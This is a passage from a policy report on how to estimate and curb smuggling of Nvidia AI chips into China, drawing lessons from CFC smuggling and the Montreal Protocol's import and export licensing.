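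The same day, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. It has three directors, will hire outside experts, and must meet at least once a quarter. Nvidia's trade compliance team will report directly to the committee, which may make it easier for staff to object to a profitable sale. The company has also created the job of chief compliance officer, though it was still considering candidates on 30 November.

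Jensen Huang answered questions from House members in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and testified in the Senate two days later. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators he did not think Nvidia had ever supplied restricted chips to a buyer it believed was sending them to China or would do so. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, had not thought Alice Huang was a spy, and had never given her confidential information. He also said "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government.

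His denial is about what Nvidia believed, but under American export rules, a seller can be treated as knowing about a diversion if it was aware of a high probability of one and consciously disregarded the facts or avoided learning them. A new company with little cash and no customers that suddenly orders billions of dollars' worth of chips deserves careful questions. Alibaba's commitment may explain how Megaspeed could pay, but it was also a reason to ask who controlled Megaspeed.

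Huang told the Senate that he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking Nvidia chips to China. That is surprisingly late, because reporters had already found vendors in Shenzhen selling banned Nvidia chips in June 2023.

None of this proves that Nvidia broke the law. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Critics may not be fully convinced, because President Trump had publicly supported Huang and Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. But no public evidence shows that Nvidia knowingly supplied a smuggler. There is a stronger case that Nvidia was careless in its checks. McGuire calls it a "massive compliance failure", and *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) had reported in October that American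 officials saw gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

Senators also asked Huang repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number. Nvidia may not have a complete count, since other companies built and sold many of the servers. McGuire wants investigators to use the records of Nvidia and all its customers to count the chips that went to each data center. He also wants companies to check buyers as strictly as banks and exporters do under sanctions law, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). If Nvidia required every server builder and reseller to report deliveries by serial number, the next count could be done in days, without a criminal investigation.

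## How can anyone tell how much gets through?

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China or the CFCs smuggled across borders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Estimates of CFC smuggling were no better, but CFCs end up in the air, where scientists can measure them without relying on anyone's records. In 2018 such measurements revealed a large illegal source. No equally good check exists for chips, although random inspections could provide part of one.

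### Estimating from seizures

In the mid-1990s, estimates of the illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances ran as high as 20,000 tonnes a year, worth $150 million to $300 million. Brack and colleagues' 2006 estimate of 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs depends heavily on their assumption that illegal trade was 10 to 20 percent the size of legal trade.

The percentage came from a few places where someone had looked closely. Philippine authorities estimated that 15 to 20 percent of the CFCs shipped to the country in 2002 arrived without permits. Smugglers brought about 900 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances into India over twelve months in 1999 and 2000, roughly 20 percent of national consumption. One Indonesian smuggler told undercover investigators that his company imported 1,800 tonnes of CFCs a year, equal to 65 percent of what the country declared.

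People tend to look hardest where they already suspect a problem, so these countries may have had more smuggling than most. The investigators' other evidence points to a larger total. In 2005, conversations with seven Chinese companies suggested that they illegally exported more than 8,000 tonnes a year, more than the low estimate for the entire world. But dealers talking to a possible customer have a reason to exaggerate. Brack and colleagues also say the 8,000 tonnes equals 30 percent of China's legal exports, but their own footnote puts those exports at 7,364 tonnes, which is less than the 8,000 tonnes itself.

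Seizures are firmer evidence, but only of what officers caught. To get from there to a total, someone has to know how much officers miss:

*amount smuggled = amount seized / share of smuggled goods that officers seize*

Thai authorities seized 7 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 2004 and apparently 88 tonnes in 2005. (Brack and colleagues print the second figure as 88,000 tonnes, which is more than world CFC consumption in 2004, so they must have meant kilograms.) Smugglers moved 880 tonnes in 2005 if officers caught 10 percent of the trade, and 8,800 tonnes if they caught 1 percent. The increase in seizures could mean that smuggling grew, that Thai customs improved, or both.

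Chip seizures have the same problem, and there are fewer of them. In June 2026, Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The paperwork described them as computer components. The seizure was large by the standards of the CFC trade, but a tiny fraction of what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case alone.

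### Comparing exports with imports

Cross-checking means comparing what one country records as exports with what its partner records as imports. The Montreal Protocol's secretariat first tried this in 2004, using world totals for 1997 to 2002. Reported imports and exports of all controlled substances differed by about 5 percent on average. For CFCs the gap was almost 13 percent. The largest gap was for methyl chloroform in 2002, when reported exports exceeded reported imports by 74 percent.

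Errors can cancel out in an average. Over all six years, exports of methyl chloroform were only 1 percent higher than imports, because large gaps in the other direction offset the one in 2002. The secretariat also found the overall gap grew from 5 to nearly 13 percent when it weighted each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. It suspected exporters and importers were sometimes reporting the same shipment as different substances.

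In five of the six years, recorded imports of CFCs exceeded recorded exports. Simple smuggling would not explain this, because traders who declare an export and then sell the gas at home should make recorded exports the higher figure. One likely reason is that many countries had no export licenses and kept poor records of what left. Honest mistakes were also common. One importer's records, for example, listed a legal refrigerant under the customs code for CFC-12.

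A joint project of the UN Environment Programme and the Swedish government compared trade between individual countries. It found gaps of up to 2,000 tonnes a year. A related UN report gave examples from customs data, chosen because the gaps were large:

| CFC shipments | Exporter's record (tonnes) | Importer's record (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| India to Thailand, 2001 | 3,472 | 877 |
| China to Thailand, 2001 | 308 | 1,653 |
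| China to Indonesia, 2004 | 1,529 | 248 |
| Singapore to Malaysia, 2004 | 801 | 124 |

Such figures are easy to misread, as the two Thai rows show. India and China together recorded 3,780 tonnes of exports to Thailand, and Thailand recorded 2,530 tonnes of imports from the two. Thai officers may have recorded some Indian gas as Chinese, which would explain more than half of the Indian gap. The remaining gap of 1,250 tonnes could be smuggling, bad records or shipments that went somewhere else. Finding out would require tracing the individual shipments.

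Cross-checking also misses any shipment declared under the same false name at both ends. For example, if CFC-12 is declared as HCFC-22 both when it leaves China and when it enters Indonesia, the two records match.

The comparison may work better for chips, because buyers in China have less reason to lie to customs. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. A smuggler has to deceive officials in Malaysia or the United States, but can often declare the goods honestly on arrival. Consistent with this, a September 2026 analysis summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

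If the missing $3.2 billion was all eight-chip servers at $500,000 each, it would be 6,400 servers, or about 51,000 chips. But some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. China might record a server as Malaysian because a factory assembled it there, even if the seller shipped it from another country. Customs codes are also too broad to distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out. The gap is a good reason to ask Malaysian and Chinese importers for invoices, but it does not yet show how many chips were smuggled.

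Records of individual shipments are more exact but cover far less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only shipments whose documents explicitly mentioned the chips, so it would have missed any labeled "computer parts".

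### Estimating from known cases and sellers

The most cited early estimate for chips is from CNAS, which put the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers modeled smuggling through shell companies and through real cloud businesses. They chose a range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. A computer repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and added up the results.

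CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips. Together, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips it does not have, and several sellers may advertise the same ones.

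Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled by working from both ends of the route. To compare different chip models, it counted in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's computing speed divided by that of an H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as more than two.

At the export end, Epoch AI listed public allegations from prosecutors and reporters, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total for claims that might be false and for diversion that nobody had discovered. The second adjustment matters most. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion really reached China:

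| Share of diversion that becomes public | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 25 percent of chip smuggling is detected, with a wide range around that figure. Nobody has measured the actual share, so the estimate is a guess based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It is a reasonable guess, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of past shipments.

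Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for roughly 250,000 of the 282,000. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips the company imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI allowed that possibly none of them had gone to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List over suspected diversion (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The listing makes diversion more plausible but does not establish how many chips were involved.

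At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold, then added chips that buyers had arranged to import themselves. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with about 82 percent of smuggled chips passing through them. Middle values for the first two, 75 sellers and 1,565 chips, give

*75 × 1,565 / 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips*

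The sales figure per seller is the weakest part, because its upper limit is almost 60 times its lower one.

The export end produced a middle estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the Chinese end produced 700,000. Epoch AI combined them to get 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. It also compared its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

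| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate (chips) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its model of sellers from CNAS. All three also rely on many of the same news reports. If the reporters happened to meet unusually large dealers, all three estimates would be too high.

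It would still be hard to argue that smuggling was trivial.

The Financial Times found that sellers in China sold more than $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips in about three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. None of the three estimates covers 2026, when arrests and higher prices changed the market.

### Purchases by blacklisted universities

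Chinese public bodies often publish what they buy, including restricted chips. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, November 2026) describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Northwestern Polytechnical University researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. It bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). It also signed five contracts to rent computing power from Chinese companies. Beihang University, which has close ties to the defense industry, bought four A800s, an older Nvidia chip, in April.

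A CNN investigation eight days later found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two with military ties had done so in the previous few months. Costello (2026), of the business-intelligence company WireScreen, had already analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies involved in the purchases.

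These records are good evidence that some of the buyers the controls most target still get chips, but poor evidence of how many chips get through. The outright purchases Baptista itemizes total 20 chips, and C4ADS found 56 in a separate set of records covering about six months. Private companies do not have to publish their orders, and a university that wants to avoid attention can rent computing power or leave the chip's name out of the notice.

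The records also seldom show how a chip reached China. Some H200s enter China under license, so a university's supplier might have bought one from a lawful importer. Reselling it to a blacklisted university without a license would still break American rules, but better border checks would not have stopped the sale.

### How the air revealed a secret source of CFC-11

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. Sunlight destroys it high in the atmosphere, but slowly, so a molecule lasts about 50 years on average. Scientists can therefore estimate how much the world releases from how quickly the total falls:

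*emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total*

Suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of a CFC and loses 2 percent a year, or 110,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 60,000. Old foam leaks for decades, so some emissions were bound to continue after production ended, but they should have declined gradually.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in the gas's concentration had slowed by about half after 2012. Their simple model implied that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. More detailed simulations confirmed a rise but suggested it could be as little as half as large, because changes in the upper atmosphere might explain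 the rest. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions a year later, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They combined frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because many other regions have no station close enough to detect it.

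In 2021, Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had then fallen by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes (±10,000). In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China were back below their 2008–2012 level. They suggested that the published findings, followed by action from the Chinese government and industry, may have helped.

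The estimated change in CFC-11 emissions had a smaller margin of error than the estimated level in 2019. An error in the gas's assumed lifetime affects every year's estimate in much the same way, so most of it cancels out when scientists compare two years.

Air sampling has limits too. The first paper on the rise in CFC-11 emissions appeared about six years after the rise began. Sampling also measures only gas that has escaped, and much of the illegal CFC-11 may still be inside foam. It can reveal hidden production, but it can't show that gas crossed a border illegally. In 2002, a scientific assessment found that CFC concentrations were consistent with reported production, even though smuggling was common in Asia at the time, because factories had lawfully made and reported much of the smuggled gas.

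### What could do the same for chips?

Hidden production is a minor concern for chips, and the main unknown is where lawfully made chips have gone. Several kinds of evidence could help trace them, but none combines information on every chip the way the atmosphere combines emissions of a gas from every source.

Electricity use is the closest physical equivalent, since every running chip needs power. Nvidia's large B300 installations draw about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would use about 840 megawatts. That is less than 0.1 percent of China's average electricity demand, which is more than 1,100 gigawatts, and too little to show up in national statistics. Power records for a single building would be more useful, but American officials cannot demand them in China, and the records wouldn't show whether the chips were Nvidia's or Huawei's.

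Satellite images can reveal large data centers by their buildings, cooling equipment and power connections. Outside analysts can then estimate a site's computing power. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The biggest sites are becoming harder to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that a leading one could eventually need 9 gigawatts of power. But satellite images don't show which chips are inside, and a few hundred smuggled chips would fit in an ordinary office building. Lists of known sites are also far from complete. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that one widely used dataset of AI supercomputers covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity.

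The models themselves provide another clue. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train one is

*operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 475 years, so a developer would need around 1,900 of them to finish in three months. If a company has no legal access to that much computing power, someone should ask where it trained the model.

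But the computing power may have come from a rented data center in Malaysia. Developers can also withhold the figures or use more efficient methods. The calculation also leaves out failed experiments and the chips that serve users. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. That shows how much Chinese developers relied on foreign hardware, but they had bought some of it before the controls or under license.

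Another approach is to subtract the chips that analysts can locate from the number produced. According to Epoch AI, five American cloud companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which narrows the search. But smuggling is estimated at only about 3 percent of the world total, so a 3 percent error in the production figures or the count of installed chips would be as large as the smuggling itself.

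Chips that report their own location could provide the best measurement, if officials check a random sample of them. Suppose 2 million registered chips are outside the United States and officials ask the owners of 1,000 to prove where the chips are. If 30 cannot be accounted for, the missing share is about 3 percent, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. That implies roughly 60,000 missing chips, and probably between 40,000 and 80,000. Epoch AI's range is much wider because Epoch has to guess how much smuggling goes undiscovered, which a random sample makes unnecessary.

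Such a sample would still leave out chips that nobody registered, including most of those already in China. Some registered chips that inspectors couldn't find might be broken or resold to a lawful buyer, so officials would need to follow up on each one. The sample also wouldn't show how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs identity checks on cloud customers to find out how much computing power China uses that way.

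### What an enforcer can claim

An agency can fairly claim to have stopped a particular shipment or closed a route, and it can use proven cases to give a minimum size for the illegal trade. Because it does not know the total, it cannot say what percentage of smuggling it prevents.

A change in the number of arrests does not show whether smuggling is growing or shrinking, because arrests also depend on how much of the smuggling investigators find. If smugglers move 1,000 servers and investigators find 10 percent, they find 100. If smuggling then falls by half and investigators find 20 percent, they still find 100, and the agency's annual figures do not show the improvement.

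A lack of evidence is just as ambiguous. When the Financial Times asked about the $1 billion in sales, Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". How much that reply means depends on how hard the company had looked.

Prices are more informative because they reflect all the chips on the market, not only those investigators know about. In 2004, the Protocol's technical advisers used CFC prices to check reported figures. Reported production had been below reported consumption every year from 1994 to 2002, which should have caused shortages, yet prices reached their lowest levels in that period. The advisers concluded that the reported figures were doubtful. The price of an eight-chip B300 server in China roughly tripled between April and November 2026, which suggests that these servers have become harder to get. Demand also grew, so it is unclear from the price how much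 of the increase enforcement caused.

BIS could make a stronger claim by checking a random sample of exported chips every year with the same method. The estimated total might be wrong, but as with CFC-11, errors that stay the same each year would largely cancel out of the trend. If the share of missing chips fell from 3 percent to 1 percent, BIS would have good evidence that diversion was declining, provided smugglers had not moved to chips outside the sample.

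## Would import and export licensing on the ozone model work for chips?

Licensing on the ozone model would partly work for chips. Under that model, a shipment needs an export license from the country it leaves and an import license from the country it enters, so a smuggler has to deceive two sets of officials, who can compare their records. The United States could copy some of this on its own, but the most useful part is having a second government check the buyer, which requires countries such as Malaysia to cooperate. Even a willing government would struggle with servers that arrive as declared and leave again a month later.

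### What Article 4B requires

The Parties to the Montreal Protocol added the licensing rule, Article 4B, in their 1997 *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Every country that ratifies the amendment must license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. The rule had to cover used gas because smugglers were selling new CFCs as recycled. Each country had to set up its licensing system by January 2000 or within three months of the article taking effect there, whichever was later. Developing countries covered by Article 5 could delay licensing methyl bromide until 2002 and HCFCs until 2005.

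The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Risk Assessment of Illegal Trade in HCFCs* says licensing arrived "somewhat belatedly". In 1995 the treaty's members gave themselves two years to add it, and the amendment did not take effect until November 1999. By then smuggling was declining in the United States and Europe and moving to developing countries. Brack and colleagues point out that bringing CFCs into a country that had no licensing system was probably not illegal.

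Article 4B does not define a license or say what one must contain, but the members filled in some of the detail through separate decisions. *Decision IX/8*, from the same 1997 meeting, says that licensing should help prevent illegal trade, for example by letting the exporting and importing countries compare records. It also asked each country to name an officer to handle requests to do so. In 2002, *Decision XIV/7* made clear that a controlled chemical stays controlled whatever customs code it is shipped under. In 2005, *Decision XVII/16* urged members to license re-exports and, "if technically and administratively feasible", goods in transit. It also told the treaty's secretariat to pass exporters' figures on to the importing countries.

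Most of these decisions only urge or encourage countries to act. A country could therefore meet its binding obligation by issuing licenses without ever comparing them with other countries' licenses, and Brack and colleagues found that countries almost never made such comparisons. The Parties responded to that finding with *Decision XVIII/18* (2006), which mostly urged countries to do what they had already agreed to do.

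Coverage improved over time. At the end of 2005, 137 countries had ratified the amendment, but only 107 of them had a licensing system. Another 37 had set one up without ratifying. Members later extended the requirement to HFCs, and the Parties' *Decision XXXVII/10* records that 162 of the 169 countries bound by it have reported a system. The treaty has a committee that follows up on individual countries. Its agenda, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), has since listed Djibouti and San Marino under HFC licensing.

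### One shipment through a well-run system

This hypothetical example follows a container with 15.6 tonnes of CFC-12 that a Chinese producer sells to an importer in Argentina in 2006. Brack and colleagues considered Argentina's system a good model for others, and China had just announced tighter rules. The steps below combine the two countries' procedures with the exchange of records that Decision IX/8 recommends.

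1. The importer, who is already registered and has a quota, applies to Argentina's ozone office for a license for this one shipment. The application gives the gas's origin, value, intended use and place of storage.
2. The producer applies for a Chinese export license. It names the buyer and the destination port, and shows evidence that the buyer may lawfully import the gas.
3. The two ozone offices send each other copies of their licenses.
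4. When the container arrives, Argentine customs checks it against the import license before releasing it.
5. The importer has 48 hours to enter the shipment in the licensing system, and 60 days to hand in the customs declaration and the carrier's receipt.
6. The two offices compare the amount that left with the amount that arrived, and both countries include it in their yearly reports to the secretariat.

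Suppose a broker sells the gas in Miami instead of delivering it to Argentina. China's office would have a record of an export with no matching arrival, and Argentina's would have an unused import license, for which its computer sends an alert after 30 days. To hide the diversion, the broker would also have to fake an arrival in Argentina.

One full-time employee ran Argentina's licensing system. The country's producer and its two main importers told Brack and colleagues that the system added very little to their costs.

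### Where licensing failed

Most countries had weaker licensing systems than this in 2006. A review for the Multilateral Fund found that only three of the nine developing countries it examined licensed exports. Governments often assumed that a country with no CFC factory didn't need export licenses. Laos had no registered exporters and had reported no exports in recent years, yet 27 of the 46 seizures that Thai customs reported for 2003 to 2005 involved material smuggled from Laos.

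Licenses also differed too much to compare easily. Some countries licensed each shipment, while others licensed a company for a whole year. Chinese firms exported to many Indonesian companies when Indonesia had licensed only one importer. Even inside the European Union, a customs officer could not always verify a license from another member state, because the shared database did not show every country all the data.

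Ozone offices knew which companies had licenses, and customs officers saw the goods, but in many countries the two agencies rarely communicated. Some customs services refused to give the ozone office their import figures or handed them over months later. The Philippines adopted a simple remedy, a written agreement between the two agencies.

Customs codes also made some controlled chemicals hard to identify. Nearly every country uses the Harmonized System, in which the World Customs Organization assigns a six-digit code to each product or group of products. CFC-12 had its own code, but all HCFCs shared one. Traders could properly declare a mixture by its purpose, so a pesticide containing methyl bromide could have the same code as one without it.

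Countries can add their own digits to customs codes to make finer distinctions. In 1997 the Parties to the Montreal Protocol sought separate national codes for the most common HCFCs (*Decision IX/22*), and in 2003 the World Customs Organization recommended them. But by 2006 only eight of 53 customs services had reported using the codes recommended in 2003. Some small Pacific states used only the first two or four digits of any code.

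### Asking the importing government first

Under prior informed consent, the importing government confirms a shipment before it leaves. The Basel Convention already required this for hazardous waste, and UNEP's *Report of the workshop on illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances* (2005) lists a similar procedure among the ideas that the ozone treaty's members had proposed. Making it compulsory would have required amending the ozone treaty again, which would have taken years. In January 2006, countries in South Asia, South-East Asia and the Pacific started a voluntary version called informal prior informed consent, or iPIC.

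Each country gives the others a list of its registered importers and exporters. When an ozone office issues an import license, it should send a copy to the exporting country within five working days. If the exporting country has not received the copy within 15 days of an export application, it may decide for itself whether to allow the shipment.

In March 2020, a chemical company asked China's licensing office for permission to export 72 tonnes of HCFC-22 to Thailand, according to UNEP's *OzonAction's iPIC system helps prevent an illegal shipment of 72 tonnes* (2020). Cooling Post's *Illegal shipment of 72 tonnes of R22 blocked* reports that the office was suspicious because the order was large, a third party had arranged it, and it followed other recent requests from Thailand. The office queried its Thai counterpart, and the shipment never left. A large order placed through a middleman should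 also worry a chip seller.

Countries still use the system, and their queries rose from about 100 a year before 2020 to more than 3,000 in 2023. UNEP OzonAction, the UN branch that operates the system, counted 112 member countries plus the European Union in October 2025.

| iPIC queries, 2023 and 2024 | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All shipments queried | 250,465 | 100% |
| Rejected | 1,895 | 0.8% |
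| Final outcome not reported to UNEP | 105,673 | 42% |

Countries rejected 1.3 percent of the shipments with a reported outcome. The reasons included exceeded quotas, missing licenses, and forged papers. Over ten years, countries stopped more than 7,000 tonnes. That is useful for a system that consists mostly of officials messaging each other, but it does not show how much smuggling iPIC prevents. Some rejected shipments were probably honest mistakes, and a smuggler who expects a query can use a false chemical name that nobody will ask about.

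### What an American chip license involves

A company that wants to export controlled chips, or re-export them from abroad, applies to BIS for a license. The application states what the chips are, how many there are and who will use them. The chips' Export Control Classification Number indicates which American controls apply. BIS can refuse the application or approve it with conditions, such as the laboratory tests and user screening it requires for H200 sales to China.

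Before the goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically and receives a transaction number. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all see the filing. Companies also have invoices, purchase orders, end-user statements, transport documents and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could check these records against each other. BIS has the authority to do this itself, but they say it is unclear how systematically it does.

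The original seller is generally not responsible for diversion after a resale unless it knew what the reseller intended or avoided finding out. BIS can also penalize foreign resellers, but it may need their governments' help to see their records.

The paperwork is at least as detailed as Argentina's, but nearly all of it comes from the seller and the buyer, and only one government examines it. If servers licensed for Malaysia never arrive, there is no unused Malaysian import license to alert officials.

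The ozone treaty also gave importing governments a reason to police imports, because each had a limit on its own consumption and unexpected imports could put it over. Malaysia has no such limit on AI chips, and new data centers bring it investment. Its main reason to help enforce export controls is that the United States might otherwise restrict its chip supply.

The H200 trade with China already has controls at both ends, since BIS licenses the exports and Beijing restricts the imports. But the two governments have different aims, and Beijing's approval of H200 imports gives BIS no information about the Blackwell servers on sale in Shenzhen.

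### Which parts could the United States copy?

| Part of the ozone model | New American law? | Willing partner? | International agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs code for AI servers | Probably not | Yes, for matching codes abroad | Only for a worldwide six-digit code |
| Common electronic license | Perhaps, to share confidential filings | Yes | Yes, for one standard form everywhere |
| Confirmation by the importing government | Probably not | Yes | Not for an informal version |
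| List of barred traders | No, BIS has one | Helpful | No |
| List of approved traders | Probably not | Helpful | No |

A customs code for AI servers would be the easiest measure to introduce. The existing codes are too broad to show how much of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures consists of AI servers. The worldwide codes change only every five or six years, but the United States and Malaysia could each add their own digits to them sooner, as Argentina did for individual HCFCs. The new codes would have to cover loose chips and circuit boards too, or smugglers would ship those instead. Port officers can't measure a chip's performance, so the definition should refer to a published list of models.

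A smuggler could still write "computer parts" on the form. But if AI servers had a specific code, that description would be wrong rather than vague, which should make the smuggler easier to punish. The code would also help honest officers find the shipments worth inspecting.

A common electronic license would do more, because it could list serial numbers. Ozone officials could only compare quantities, so 15 tonnes of one gas could pass as 15 tonnes of another if nobody tested it. With chips, the American, Taiwanese and Malaysian authorities could check that the same machines appeared in all their records. A smuggler can move a serial number sticker to another machine, but attestation would detect the swap once the machine was running.

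The paperwork should be manageable. Brack and colleagues cite the British office that licenses trade in rough diamonds under the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep conflict diamonds off the market. Its staff of three issued almost 250 licenses a month. The 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for Chinese companies in six months would fill about 110,000 servers. At 100 servers per shipment, that makes 1,100 shipments, which two to three people could license in six months at the diamond office's pace. BIS would need more staff to find out who really owns each buyer, which takes much longer than issuing a certificate.

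Agreeing on a single form is harder. Brack and colleagues thought minimum standards made more sense than replacing national systems that worked reasonably well. For chips, the minimum could be to record the model, serial numbers, seller, buyer, end user and data center address. American export filings are confidential, so BIS would need a legal basis for sharing them.

Confirmation by the importing government would help most against fake buyers. Before a large shipment left, BIS could ask Malaysia whether a buyer was registered there and whether its data center had enough power for the machines. A firm like Janford Realtor, which allegedly posed as a chip buyer in Florida, would have trouble passing that check. BIS could probably make confirmation a license condition, but it can't force Malaysia to answer.

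Licensing rules have to say what happens when the importing country doesn't answer a request for confirmation. In 2005 the ozone treaty's members recommended that exporters of CFCs get written confirmation from the importing country. European companies asked twice and, if they heard nothing, shipped the CFCs anyway. The US government did not ask, because no country had responded to a similar request earlier. For AI chips, a large shipment to an unfamiliar buyer should not go ahead without confirmation, because servers that reach China are almost impossible to recover.

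A more basic limit of consent before shipment is that it can't detect diversion after delivery. In the Super Micro case, the buyer was a real company in Southeast Asia and the servers allegedly reached the region, so the buyer's government could have confirmed the order in good faith. Catching the diversion that allegedly followed would have required another check after delivery. BIS could borrow Argentina's idea of an open license and treat each license as unfinished until the chips have passed their first location check.

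Lists of barred traders already exist, and BIS's Entity List is much stronger than most of the ozone lists were. Mauritius, for instance, checked foreign suppliers against a list of Chinese companies known for illegal trade. In both trades, though, a barred company can get around the list by coming back under a new name.

A list of approved traders works better against new shell companies, because they don't start out on the list. China took this approach in 2006, when it cut the number of registered exporters of ozone-depleting substances from more than 13 to five, all of them producers, and banned exports through trading companies. BIS already approves some data centers in advance as Validated End Users. It could extend the idea to the many small resellers that handle chips.

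The United States could require server builders to sell directly to data centers. Brack and colleagues thought direct sales were impractical for refrigerants because many of the final users were small repair businesses that would find it hard to deal with a foreign chemical company. A customer that can pay $550,000 for a server can deal directly with the builder, but a ban on resellers would hurt honest resellers and some small buyers.

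Approving buyers helps only if they are checked carefully first. Megaspeed, for example, became a certified Nvidia cloud provider before it had any customers. An approved list with standards like that would make smuggling easier, because other sellers would assume that someone had already vetted the buyer.

### Delay and the burden on honest buyers

Honest traders worried about delay in the ozone system too. Indian producers opposed a license for every shipment for that reason. Japanese officials thought prior consent would take too long, since Japan's foreign ministry would have to pass each request to the other country's government, whose ozone office would then have to confirm it. The concern remains, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists, among the questions members still face, how to strengthen licensing without adding burdens on developing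 countries.

Delay costs more for chips, because they lose value as newer ones come out. Suppose 100 B300 servers cost $55 million and lose 30 percent of their value in a year. A 15-day wait then costs about

*$55 million × 0.30 × 15 / 365 ≈ $680,000*

or 1.2 percent of the price. CFC-12 did not go out of date. At 10 percent annual interest, the same wait on a $63,000 container would have cost about $260.

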